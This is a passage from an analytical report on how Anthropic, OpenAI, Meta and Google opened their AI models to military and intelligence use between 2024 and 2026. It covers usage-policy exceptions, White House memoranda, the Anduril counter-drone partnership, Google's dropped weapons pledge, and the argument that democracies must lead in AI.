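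Anthropic could have published the exceptions fairly easily, at least in summary, but reviewing how the agencies used Claude would have been much harder because it required cleared staff and the agencies' permission to look at their secrets. A commenter on an effective altruist forum argued that Anthropic could not guarantee how anyone used Claude on hardware it could neither control nor inspect. Anthropic came close to conceding this in its 2026 complaint, where it said that the usage policy gave it no special ability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" the government's operations. This helped Anthropic's case because the company was trying to show that it could not interfere with the military.

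### Private exceptions and public rules

OpenAI had loosened its rule for every customer at once, including any army that could buy the product, even one OpenAI had not vetted. Outsiders could see that the military ban was gone, but not how OpenAI would apply the remaining rule against harm.

An advantage of Anthropic's method is that it kept the strict rule for most customers. A private surveillance company still faced the full ban, and an intelligence agency had to persuade Anthropic to make an exception. Anthropic also announced its exceptions, whereas OpenAI had not announced its edit. Readers could see from the clause on governmental customers that the published policy did not bind everyone.

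Outsiders still had to rely on Anthropic's summary, because they couldn't see which agencies had contracts or what those contracts said. They also would not necessarily know if the terms changed. The terms for Anthropic's Pentagon partners later came to allow offensive cyber operations, but nobody could have learned this from the clause in the current *Usage Policy*, which is word for word the one from June 2024.

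## Meta and OpenAI move into defense work, October to December 2024

On October 24, 2024, two weeks before Anthropic announced its deal with Palantir, President Joe Biden ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to make more use of commercial AI. OpenAI welcomed the order the same day. On November 4, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies, and a month later OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on protecting troops from drones.

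### What Biden ordered

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, Biden observed that recent advances in AI had happened mostly outside government, and that private companies had much of the necessary computing power and expertise. He warned that the government risked losing ground to strategic competitors if it didn't act with "responsible speed." The memorandum directed agencies to procure the most powerful AI systems for purposes such as cybersecurity, counterintelligence and military logistics, according to Axios (2024).

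Much of the procurement section dealt with obstacles that a company like OpenAI would face. Biden wanted a buying process simple enough for firms without experienced contracting teams. He gave the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to form a working group, which had until May 2025 to recommend changes to the procurement rules. He also told agencies to speed up their approval of AI for national security systems.

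The Pentagon was already buying generative AI when Biden issued the memorandum. A week earlier, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) cited a count of 83 active Pentagon contracts for the technology, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. The memorandum gave this demand official backing and tried to direct more of it toward the frontier labs. But Biden left office four months before the working group's deadline, so the memorandum is better evidence of what his administration wanted than of what agencies later bought.

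### What the framework prohibited

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the rules for using these systems. It prohibited some uses and attached conditions to others, including a category of "high-impact" uses that agencies could pursue only with extra safeguards.

| Use of AI | Rule in the 2024 framework |
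|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A human must stay "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decision to start or stop using them |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Prohibited without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff |
| Making the final decision on an asylum claim | Prohibited |
| Issuing an intelligence report based only on AI output | Prohibited without a clear warning to readers; high-impact |
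| Labeling someone a suspected terrorist | High-impact if it could affect the person's safety, liberty or rights |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to an existing Pentagon directive |

Some of the prohibitions, such as the ban on using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, added little to existing law. The safeguards for high-impact uses were more demanding. Within 180 days, agencies had to start assessing the risks of each such use, testing the system in realistic conditions and training operators not to rely on it too much. Agencies were not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

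The framework had no general ban on using AI to help choose targets, and its casualty rule was based on the assumption that agencies would use AI to prepare for strikes. A lab that objected to such work therefore had to set its own limits. As written, OpenAI's rule against harming people or destroying property was much stricter than the government's rules.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that Biden's memorandum was outdated and had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates." EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the replacement gave agencies little guidance on how to protect constitutional rights. Trump did prohibit using AI for censorship and unlawful surveillance. He did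 not repeat the nuclear rule in the public text, though he ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days. Biden's restrictions were therefore still in place, at least formally, when the labs signed their Pentagon contracts in 2025.

### OpenAI's four values

OpenAI (2024) responded to Biden's memorandum with a statement on its own approach to national security. It had spent several months developing a way to assess possible partnerships, so it was preparing for this work well before Biden signed the order. Its Product Policy and National Security teams would compare each proposed use with the company's usage policies and four values:

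- **Democratic values:** AI should promote freedom, protect individual rights and foster innovation.
- **Safety:** AI should reduce risks and protect people from harm.
- **Responsibility:** AI should serve the common good and not infringe on basic rights.
- **Accountability:** AI used for national security should be subject to oversight, clear guidelines and ethical standards.

These values are too general to settle a difficult case. Suppose an army wants a model to translate intercepted messages so that it can find and kill an enemy commander who is planning an attack. Stopping the attack would protect people, but killing the commander would harm someone. OpenAI did not explain which should prevail, so the decision would depend on the reviewers.

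Case-by-case review has an advantage over a fixed list, because reviewers can consider who the customer is and reject a harmful project that no rule anticipated. But OpenAI employed the reviewers, stood to gain from the sale, and did not promise to publish their decisions. Anthropic had at least named several uses that its June exceptions would not allow.

OpenAI's examples were mild. It mentioned its work with DARPA, a bioscience research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the US Agency for International Development's use of ChatGPT to reduce paperwork. It said it might later help with logistics, translation, summarizing documents, and studying how to reduce civilian harm. It did not mention air defense, which it took up six weeks later.

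OpenAI also argued in the statement that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development." This added a geopolitical reason for defense work to the practical one it had given when it removed its military ban in January, that the ban had blocked harmless projects.

### Security hires

Meanwhile, OpenAI was recruiting people who knew the security agencies and their contractors. Nakasone, the former NSA director, had joined the board in June. In October, Dane Stuckey became chief information security officer after a decade at Palantir, most recently in the same role. According to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*, the company also hired a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy team. The Information reported that by 2026 Katrina Mulligan was OpenAI's national security partnerships chief and was helping chief executive Sam Altman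 explain a Pentagon deal to worried employees.

The first two appointments are weak evidence of a plan to sell to the military. Any frontier lab has to protect its models from foreign spies, and both Nakasone and Stuckey knew how to defend networks. Lazzaro acknowledged that Stuckey's hiring alone might have been only about security. OpenAI's partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies quickly, was a stronger sign, because a company doesn't need a government reseller to protect its own network. OpenAI hoped to win Pentagon work through the partnership, according to a Forbes report that Lazzaro cited.

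### Chinese military researchers and Llama

Meta moved into defense after awkward publicity about its Llama model. On November 1, the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built an AI tool on Llama. Six researchers from three institutions had described the tool, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

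The researchers started with an early version of Llama that had 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended ChatBIT to process intelligence and answer questions about operational decisions, and hoped later to try it in strategic planning and command. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or specify whether anyone was using the tool.

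Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most models. The comparison is a little misleading, because Llama had already been through that initial training and fine-tuning takes far fewer examples. She still had good reason to doubt how much the researchers had achieved, because ChatBIT used a small model from 2023 and no one had tested it independently.

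Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the US government has linked to the PLA, also described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's signals. Another paper covered the use of Llama in policing. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorized and broke its rules.

### Meta's exception for the United States and its allies

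Three days after the Reuters report, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. According to the Deccan Herald, the decision was an exception to Meta's ban on military use, which stayed in place for everyone else. Meta's approach was closer to Anthropic's exceptions than to OpenAI's repeal, although Meta did not announce a list of uses that were still prohibited or a review of individual projects. Clegg wrote that the countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully.

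Clegg named 14 partner companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, a defense contractor in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities." This work was much closer to combat than anything OpenAI had mentioned in October, though Clegg didn't specify whether he meant digital or physical vulnerabilities.

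His main argument was that China and other US competitors were racing to develop their own open models, one of which might become a world standard, as the Linux operating system had. He wanted the standard to be American. Meta had a large commercial stake in which models were adopted. Fortune (2024) read the post as, perhaps above all, an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. Officials in Washington were then debating whether companies should release such models at all, and the ChatBIT story helped those who wanted restrictions. If American agencies and contractors depended on Llama, it would be harder to argue that releasing it only helped China.

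The Reuters report may have influenced when Meta made its announcement, but it probably didn't cause the policy. Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its software, and Meta could hardly have lined up 14 partners over a weekend. The report did expose a problem with the ban, which had discouraged law-abiding American contractors from using Llama for defense but hadn't stopped PLA researchers. Meta cited a foreign rival when it exempted the United States, which comes closer to racing than OpenAI's edit in January. The exemption removed little real protection, however, because Meta had never been able to enforce the ban once someone had downloaded Llama.

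Meta has since widened the exception. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) that the company had extended it in late 2024 to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States. In September 2025, when he was writing, Meta was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Kaplan pointed out that governments could run Llama on their own classified systems without sending data to an outside AI company. This is an advantage for an intelligence agency, but it also means Meta can't see what the agency does with the model.

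Kaplan described only one military project in any detail, a US Army pilot that used AI with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs. Meta was also building military equipment itself, through a partnership with Anduril to develop wearable devices for soldiers.

### The partnership with Anduril

OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership on December 4, 2024. Del Valle (2024), in *OpenAI is partnering with defense tech company Anduril*, described it as OpenAI's first with a defense contractor. Anduril already had a $200 million contract with the Marine Corps for counter-drone systems. In its announcement, Anduril said the companies would improve such systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond to" aerial threats in real time.

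To detect a drone, a system combines signals from sensors such as radars, cameras and radio receivers. One sensor is often not enough, because small drones fly low and are easy to confuse with birds. The system then has to assess whether the object is a drone, whose it is, where it is going, and whether it might be carrying a bomb. Finally, soldiers have to decide whether to watch the drone, jam its radio link or shoot it down. They have to hurry, because a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers three kilometers in under two minutes. If several arrive at once, the soldiers also have to decide which to deal with first.

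A language model would be a poor choice for much of this work. Small, specialized programs can process a radar signal faster and more cheaply, and they don't hallucinate. A language model is more likely to be useful in the assessment, where an operator has to make sense of many kinds of information quickly. The operator could, for example, use it to compare a radar track with flight plans and earlier incident reports, and learn that the object is probably a surveillance drone of a type seen there the week before.

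OpenAI and Anduril said they would explore how models could rapidly combine time-sensitive data, reduce operators' workload and improve their awareness of the situation. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* reported that OpenAI's tools would join Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting sensors and weapons and presenting their data to operators. The Pentagon was already experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East. Defense One suggested that the deal might be connected to a new $100 million contract under which Anduril would gather and organize battlefield data. The companies did not disclose the deal's financial terms.

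Anduril's main contribution to the models would be its library of data on drone threats and counter-drone operations, little of which OpenAI could have found on the public internet. The companies did not describe what the library contained, but useful material would include sensor recordings of known drones and records of how operators responded to them. A model could learn to tell one kind of drone from another using the recordings, and to recommend a response using the operators' records. A model that recommends firing has a much larger part in the use of force than one that only identifies the target.

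The project was hard to reconcile with the literal wording of OpenAI's rules. In October the company had written that nobody could use its technology to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons." A system that shoots down drones is a weapon that destroys property. OpenAI must have thought either that the rule did not cover the defense of troops, or that its model's role in the shooting was too small to count. In January it had declined to explain what the rule covered, and the Anduril deal showed that it was willing to interpret the rule narrowly.

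Anduril justified the partnership by citing an "accelerating race" with China to lead the world in AI. It warned that the United States could lose the technological edge on which its security had rested for decades if the country fell behind. In his remarks for the announcement, Altman spoke of protecting American military personnel and helping the national security community use AI responsibly, and did not mention China. Both companies promised oversight and a commitment to safety but did not say who would provide the oversight.

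### The employees' questions

OpenAI employees began objecting on internal forums the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes messages the Washington Post had seen. Some employees asked for more transparency and doubted that OpenAI could limit its technology to stopping drones. They asked how it would prevent Anduril or the military from using the technology against aircraft with people on board. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Others supported the deal.

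The question about crewed aircraft was reasonable, because Anduril had listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats to American forces, although it went on to describe the project as one against drones. There was also a technical reason to ask. A counter-drone system has to recognize crewed aircraft to avoid shooting at them, so a model that helps it do this has already learned most of what it would need to pick them out as targets. Whether anyone uses it that way depends on the weapons connected to the system and the rules its operators follow.

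OpenAI's leaders replied that the partnership covered only defensive systems. They also argued that democratically elected governments needed access to the best technology, since authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the United States supplies weapons to authoritarian allies.

The staff had asked what would hold the companies to their stated intentions, and the first reply only described those intentions. A contract could have restricted the models to counter-drone work, and OpenAI could have demanded the right to inspect how Anduril used them. In the reported exchange, management doesn't appear to have pointed to either safeguard. The word "defensive" is also imprecise, because an army that can protect its troops from drones can move them closer to the enemy. The Decoder noted that Anduril itself was developing autonomous drones capable of lethal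 attacks. Still, destroying an incoming drone is morally different from killing a person, and OpenAI had picked about the most defensible military project available to it.

The reported dissent was much milder than the 2018 revolt at Google over Maven. The leaked messages don't show how many people at OpenAI objected, and the company kept the partnership.

### What followed

It is hard to tell from public evidence what the partnership has produced. Anduril's side of the work has continued, and Vincent (2026), in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, reported that the US military used Anduril's Lattice platform in a counter-drone demonstration in September 2026. The platform OpenAI agreed to improve is therefore in use against drones, but the report doesn't establish that it was running an OpenAI model.

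OpenAI has also taken on work with drones that the American military would fly itself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI joined two defense technology companies that the Pentagon had chosen to compete to develop voice-controlled software for drone swarms. OpenAI's technology would turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. Two people familiar with the matter said it would not operate the swarm, connect to its weapons or select targets. They spoke anonymously about a non-public trial, so outsiders can't check those limits. Even if the limits hold, a commander could use a swarm to attack, so management's assurance in 2024 that the Anduril project was purely defensive does not extend to this one.

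## Google's dropped weapons pledge and the argument that democracies must lead

On February 4, 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It justified its new principles partly by arguing that democracies should lead in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made the same argument in 2024, and both repeated it in March 2025 in response to the Trump administration's request for advice on AI policy.

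### The old principles and the new

Google wrote the pledge in 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven. The company set seven objectives for its AI and listed four kinds of application that it would "not design or deploy." The 2025 version, *AI Principles*, has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and no list of prohibited applications.

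| What Google would not pursue in 2018 | Closest wording in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | Google develops and deploys AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons, and other technology mainly meant to injure people or directly help to injure them | None |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None, apart from a general aim of promoting privacy and security |
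| Technology whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights | Human oversight and due diligence, to align with "user goals, social responsibility," international law and human rights |

Google had weighed benefits against risks since 2018, but its old principles also prohibited three kinds of project regardless of their benefits. If an army had wanted software to pick out targets more accurately, arguing that it would spare civilians, the weapons clause would probably have ruled it out. Under the new principles, Google's reviewers could approve the software if they believed it would save many more lives than it took.

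The commitment to international law doesn't replace the dropped weapons pledge, because much warfare is lawful, as Khlaaf had pointed out when OpenAI changed its policy. The new wording also lists the user's goals alongside the law, and a defense ministry's goals may include injuring people.

The old pledge was narrower than its reputation suggests, though. It covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was injury, and cloud services and general-purpose language models have many other uses. The 2018 principles also allowed military work such as training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The pledge mainly stopped Google from doing custom work on weapons. As in 2018, Google considers whether a project needs custom research or uses widely available technology, but this is now one factor for its reviewers to weigh. At the end of 2025, Google's *Our AI Principles* still had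 the same three headings and no prohibitions.

### How Google explained the change

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the new principles in the company's *Responsible AI*. They did not mention weapons or surveillance. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology becoming as common as mobile phones, and that bodies such as the G7 had since published their own principles. They also described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wanted like-minded companies and governments to build AI that "supports national security."

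The spread of AI is a reason to update a policy from 2018, but only the passage about competition and national security explains why Google could no longer rule out weapons.

Hassabis defended the decision more fully the following week in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that Google's values had not changed but the world had. Capable models, he said, were now available from many suppliers, in China as well as the West, and much of the technology had become a commodity. He added that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited" to do so.

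These two reasons conflict. If a defense ministry can buy similar models from several companies, it loses little when Google refuses, and Google is not uniquely suited to help. Hassabis may have meant more specialized research, since his examples were defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. But Google had expressly allowed cybersecurity work in 2018, and nothing on its list ruled out protecting people from disease. Hassabis defended a broad change with examples that required a much smaller change or none, as OpenAI had done a year earlier when it cited its DARPA project.

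Hassabis told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, although some countries were building them. Google had just deleted the written rule that would have kept it from helping to build them. He relied instead on the company having "the right committees" and the right people in senior positions. They may well make good decisions, but employees who disagree can no longer point to a rule.

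*Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune, pointed out that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration. Google may have wanted the new administration's goodwill, and it may also have wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both announced defense partnerships in the previous three months. Hassabis and Manyika cited a global competition in the same post in which Google gave up a safeguard, which is closer to racing than anything OpenAI said when it removed its ban. They did not claim that keeping the pledge would have let a rival overtake Google.

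### Earlier promises to DeepMind

DeepMind's staff had a particular reason to object. According to TIME, when Google bought the London lab in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. They hoped an independent ethics board would oversee the technology, but it met only once, and Google soon replaced it with the company-wide AI principles. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other AI team, Google Brain.

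By then Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a protest letter. They asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent them from regaining it. Google replied that its Israeli contract was not aimed at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services." Several employees told TIME that Google had little insight into what government customers did on its cloud, so it would have struggled to verify this.

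Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting that June. According to notes of the meeting, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Eight months later Google deleted the pledge that could have given employees reason to expect this. Google did not strictly contradict her, because her assurance was about DeepMind's own projects. But Google Cloud sells DeepMind's models, and a promise about what DeepMind builds does little to limit what cloud customers do with it.

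After Google dropped the pledge, a former member of its ethical AI staff, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Corporate War Machine'*, predicted that the company would probably work on technology "that can kill people." The largest known protests came only in 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 employees signed an open letter against that deal, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

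DeepMind's London staff began trying to form a union. Their demands included the restoration of Google's 2018 pledge, an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. In a ballot open only to Communication Workers Union members at the lab, 98% supported the bid. In November that union and another, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a UK government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Google said it had "acted in good faith from the outset," according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). On December 1, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) expected the lab's 1,200 London employees to vote soon.

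Others left. In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that research engineer Sofia Liguori had resigned in protest against Google's military contracts. A right to refuse would have let employees like Liguori stay without working on military projects, but it would not have stopped Google from assigning those projects to someone else.

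### The argument the labs shared

Hassabis and Manyika's sentence about democracies closely resembles one that OpenAI had published in October 2024. OpenAI wanted democracies to lead, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights"; Google's version has "equality" in place of "fairness." The fuller argument, which Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had set out in 2024, goes roughly as follows:

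1. Powerful AI is likely to arrive soon and will decide the balance of power between countries.
2. Authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build it if they can, whatever democracies do.
3. The world would be far worse off if an authoritarian government led in AI.
4. Democracies must therefore build it first and stay ahead.
5. A lead protects them only if their armed forces and intelligence agencies can use the technology.
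6. AI companies in democracies should therefore supply it to them.

Altman argued for the first four steps in a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes him as writing that there was "no third option" between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI. Altman cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner would rule the world. If authoritarian governments took the lead, he wrote, they would force companies to share user data and develop new ways to spy on people and attack computer systems.

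Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) describes Altman's four proposals: better security against theft, many more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new institutions for governing AI globally. One possible model for these institutions was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Altman did not ask anyone to arm the military. That October, OpenAI took up the military part of the argument when it wrote that AI could help democracies "deter adversaries."

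Amodei was much more explicit. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work many times faster than a person. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The first country to have them could improve its weapons, cyber operations and strategy faster than its rivals could respond.

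In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy. He argued that AI helps whoever uses it and is well suited to propaganda and surveillance. His "current guess" at a solution was an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority," which he called the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, which he called the carrot. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

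A reader could accept the first four steps and still reject the last two. Export controls on chips, for example, might preserve a lead without any lab selling to the Pentagon. A government could also develop its own military models, though more slowly and at greater expense. The fifth step is persuasive for cyber defense, where an agency with weak tools might not notice an attack. It is less persuasive for autonomous weapons, which Hassabis himself thinks nobody should have.

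### What the labs wanted from Washington

The labs drew different policy conclusions from this argument. Meyer (2025) compared the advice that the labs and Microsoft gave the White House for its AI Action Plan and found very different ideas about regulation and how to thwart China.

Anthropic focused on keeping chips away from China. It wanted tighter controls and singled out the H20, an Nvidia chip then on sale in China that could "train and run powerful models," according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). OpenAI (2025) also wanted to keep American AI from China, but focused more on selling it everywhere else. It proposed keeping the Biden administration's three tiers of countries, while moving more countries into the top tier and removing that tier's limits on computing power. It described the world outside China and its few allies as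 the "Total Addressable Market," a sales term for everyone who might buy a product. Google, which rents out computing power around the world, objected that existing export rules burdened American cloud companies too heavily.

Anthropic asked the government to build its own ability to test AI models for national security risks. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, described this as a call for the White House to oversee such testing. OpenAI wanted testing to be "purely voluntary." Under its proposal, companies that took part would be exempt from state laws on the security of frontier models and would get an easier path to government contracts, including national security work. Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that Google, like OpenAI, asked for less regulation.

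The labs also differed on what governments should be allowed to do with the models. OpenAI had a general rule against harm and four values it used to review projects. Anthropic had named several uses that its government exceptions would not cover. Google's principles, once the most specific of the three on weapons, no longer prohibited any particular use, though its product terms still applied. A lab that wants democracies to win still has to decide what, if anything, it would refuse to do for them.

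### Feeding the race

One objection is that the argument helps create the race it describes. Amodei proposed that a coalition deny China advanced chips, build military superiority and share the benefits with China only if it gave up competing. Chinese leaders who took this seriously would have good reason to speed up their own work, whatever they had planned before. American labs could then cite that speedup as proof they had been right to hurry.

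The physicist Max Tegmark called the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical views. Being first is of little use to a country that can't control the AI it has built. A temporary lead could also be dangerous, because a country that expected to lose its lead might threaten or attack its rival to stop it from catching up.

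Hassabis partly agrees with this objection. The same week he defended Google's new principles, he said that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more its development turns into a race, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He wanted international rules to prevent this, but thought the world was finding it very hard to agree on them.

Amodei gave a longer answer in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He conceded a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian countries, but he considered it unrealistic to stop or substantially slow the technology. He argued that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian governments would keep going, and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. He wanted to slow those governments by withholding chips, so that democracies could use their lead of a few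 years to develop AI more carefully.

This is a serious answer, because a country that uses its lead to be more careful isn't racing. But it depends on companies slowing down, and they are also competing with one another. Amodei proposed a shared set of laws and industry standards, but he acknowledged that US policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals of this kind. Without such rules, export controls might only let American labs race each other with less to fear from China. Amodei also claimed that no agreement with China could work, but governments have barely tried to reach one. He did see some chance of international restraint on biological weapons, since even dictatorships don't want large bioterrorist attacks.

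### Company interest and national interest

The argument also makes it easy for a company to present its own interests as the country's. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described an undertone in Altman's op-ed that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group for AI safety laws, welcomed Altman's support for cybersecurity and export controls but thought the op-ed "falls short" and wanted Congress to act more decisively.

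The clearest example is OpenAI's advice to the White House, in which the company cited competition with China as a reason to let American companies train models on copyrighted material, override state AI laws, and build more data centers. OpenAI stood to gain from all three. Some of its reasoning may be right, since a Chinese lab probably would ignore American copyright. But the national interest also includes the interests of the writers whose work the models are trained on, and an American lead does not depend on the success of any one American company.

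OpenAI argued that the two interests largely coincide, because a free market is one of the principles that make AI democratic. It took the same view in a later document on its partnerships with foreign governments. There it described offering countries a democratic alternative while those countries committed to invest in Stargate, its data center project in the United States. That arrangement could benefit both the country and the company, but OpenAI is a poor judge of whether it does.

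According to The Decoder, some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its Pentagon contract and its work with Palantir. The export controls Anthropic has asked for do hold back its Chinese competitors, but its other requests are harder to explain as attempts to limit competition. After the White House published the Action Plan, Anthropic again called for transparency standards, which would apply to Anthropic itself. Large companies can sometimes use regulation to burden smaller ones, but Amodei noted that two state transparency laws, SB 53 and RAISE, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

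He also went further than the other executives by naming AI companies themselves as a danger. He worried that they could, for example, use their products to manipulate millions of customers, and he wanted outsiders to watch the companies and their ties to government.

### Whether the government stays accountable

The sixth step assumes that a democracy's armed forces and spy agencies will remain answerable to its citizens. A writer in Current Affairs called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic." The writer thought it perverse to describe the terrible power of AI and then hand it to the American military under Trump, whom the article called an "imperialist." Some DeepMind employees feel similarly. One union supporter told Steinhorn they had joined because AI was helping authoritarian governments, including the American one.

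The objection applies whatever one thinks of Trump, because a lab can't choose who will command the army in ten years and may not be able to take back a capability once the army relies on it. Altman told Axios in July 2024 that OpenAI would "proudly work with" whoever became president. That is a reasonable position for a supplier in a democracy, but it gives no protection against a president who abuses the technology. OpenAI listed preventing governments from using AI to "control their citizens" among its democratic principles, which would apply to the US government as well as China's.

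Amodei took the objection more seriously than Altman or Hassabis did. He listed the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, and ranked democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party. Armies and police forces have always needed many people to carry out orders, and some of those people may refuse. AI could let a handful of officials run a drone army or watch a whole population without anyone else's cooperation. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries."

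On that basis he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He thought fully autonomous weapons could have legitimate uses in defense but required great caution. He also thought existing law was inadequate, because the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, then use AI to assess each citizen's loyalty. He supported new legislation to prevent this, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

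Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in July 2026 after trying to stop its Pentagon deal, drew a similar distinction in his essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He argued that a company could work with democracies to "beat China" without giving in to every demand Trump made. He also objected to building such a technology "on personal trust," which is in effect what Google was asking for when Hassabis cited its committees and senior staff.

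Amodei's answer is the best of the three, but someone has to enforce the limits it relies on. Until Congress passes the laws he wants, a lab can only write its limits into a contract or refuse to sell. The government can then buy from another lab that also believes democracies must lead but sets fewer conditions.

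## Model versions made only for government, 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June, xAI followed with Grok for Government in July, and Google introduced Gemini for Government in August. Despite their similar names, only Claude Gov was clearly a different model from the one the public could use.

### What a government version can be

A lab can put its ordinary model in a cloud that meets federal security rules. Government staff then get the same answers as any other customer, but their data stays in a system their agency has approved. A lab can also leave the model unchanged and change what a customer may do with it, by loosening a filter or rewriting the contract, as Anthropic did in June 2024. Or it can train the model further, so it responds differently to the same request.

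Retraining matters most for safety because a model trained to comply with a request will do so for anyone with access to it, whatever contract they signed. Loosening the contract makes little difference if the model still refuses.

| Product at launch | Model | Where it runs | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | GPT-4o, as sold to businesses | The agency's own Microsoft Azure cloud | OpenAI's ordinary policies |
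| Grok for Government | Grok 4, with custom models promised | Classified systems promised for later | No separate rules announced |
| Gemini for Government | Commercial Gemini models | Google's FedRAMP High cloud | No separate rules announced |
| Claude Gov | Claude with further training | Classified networks, through partners | Looser terms for government |

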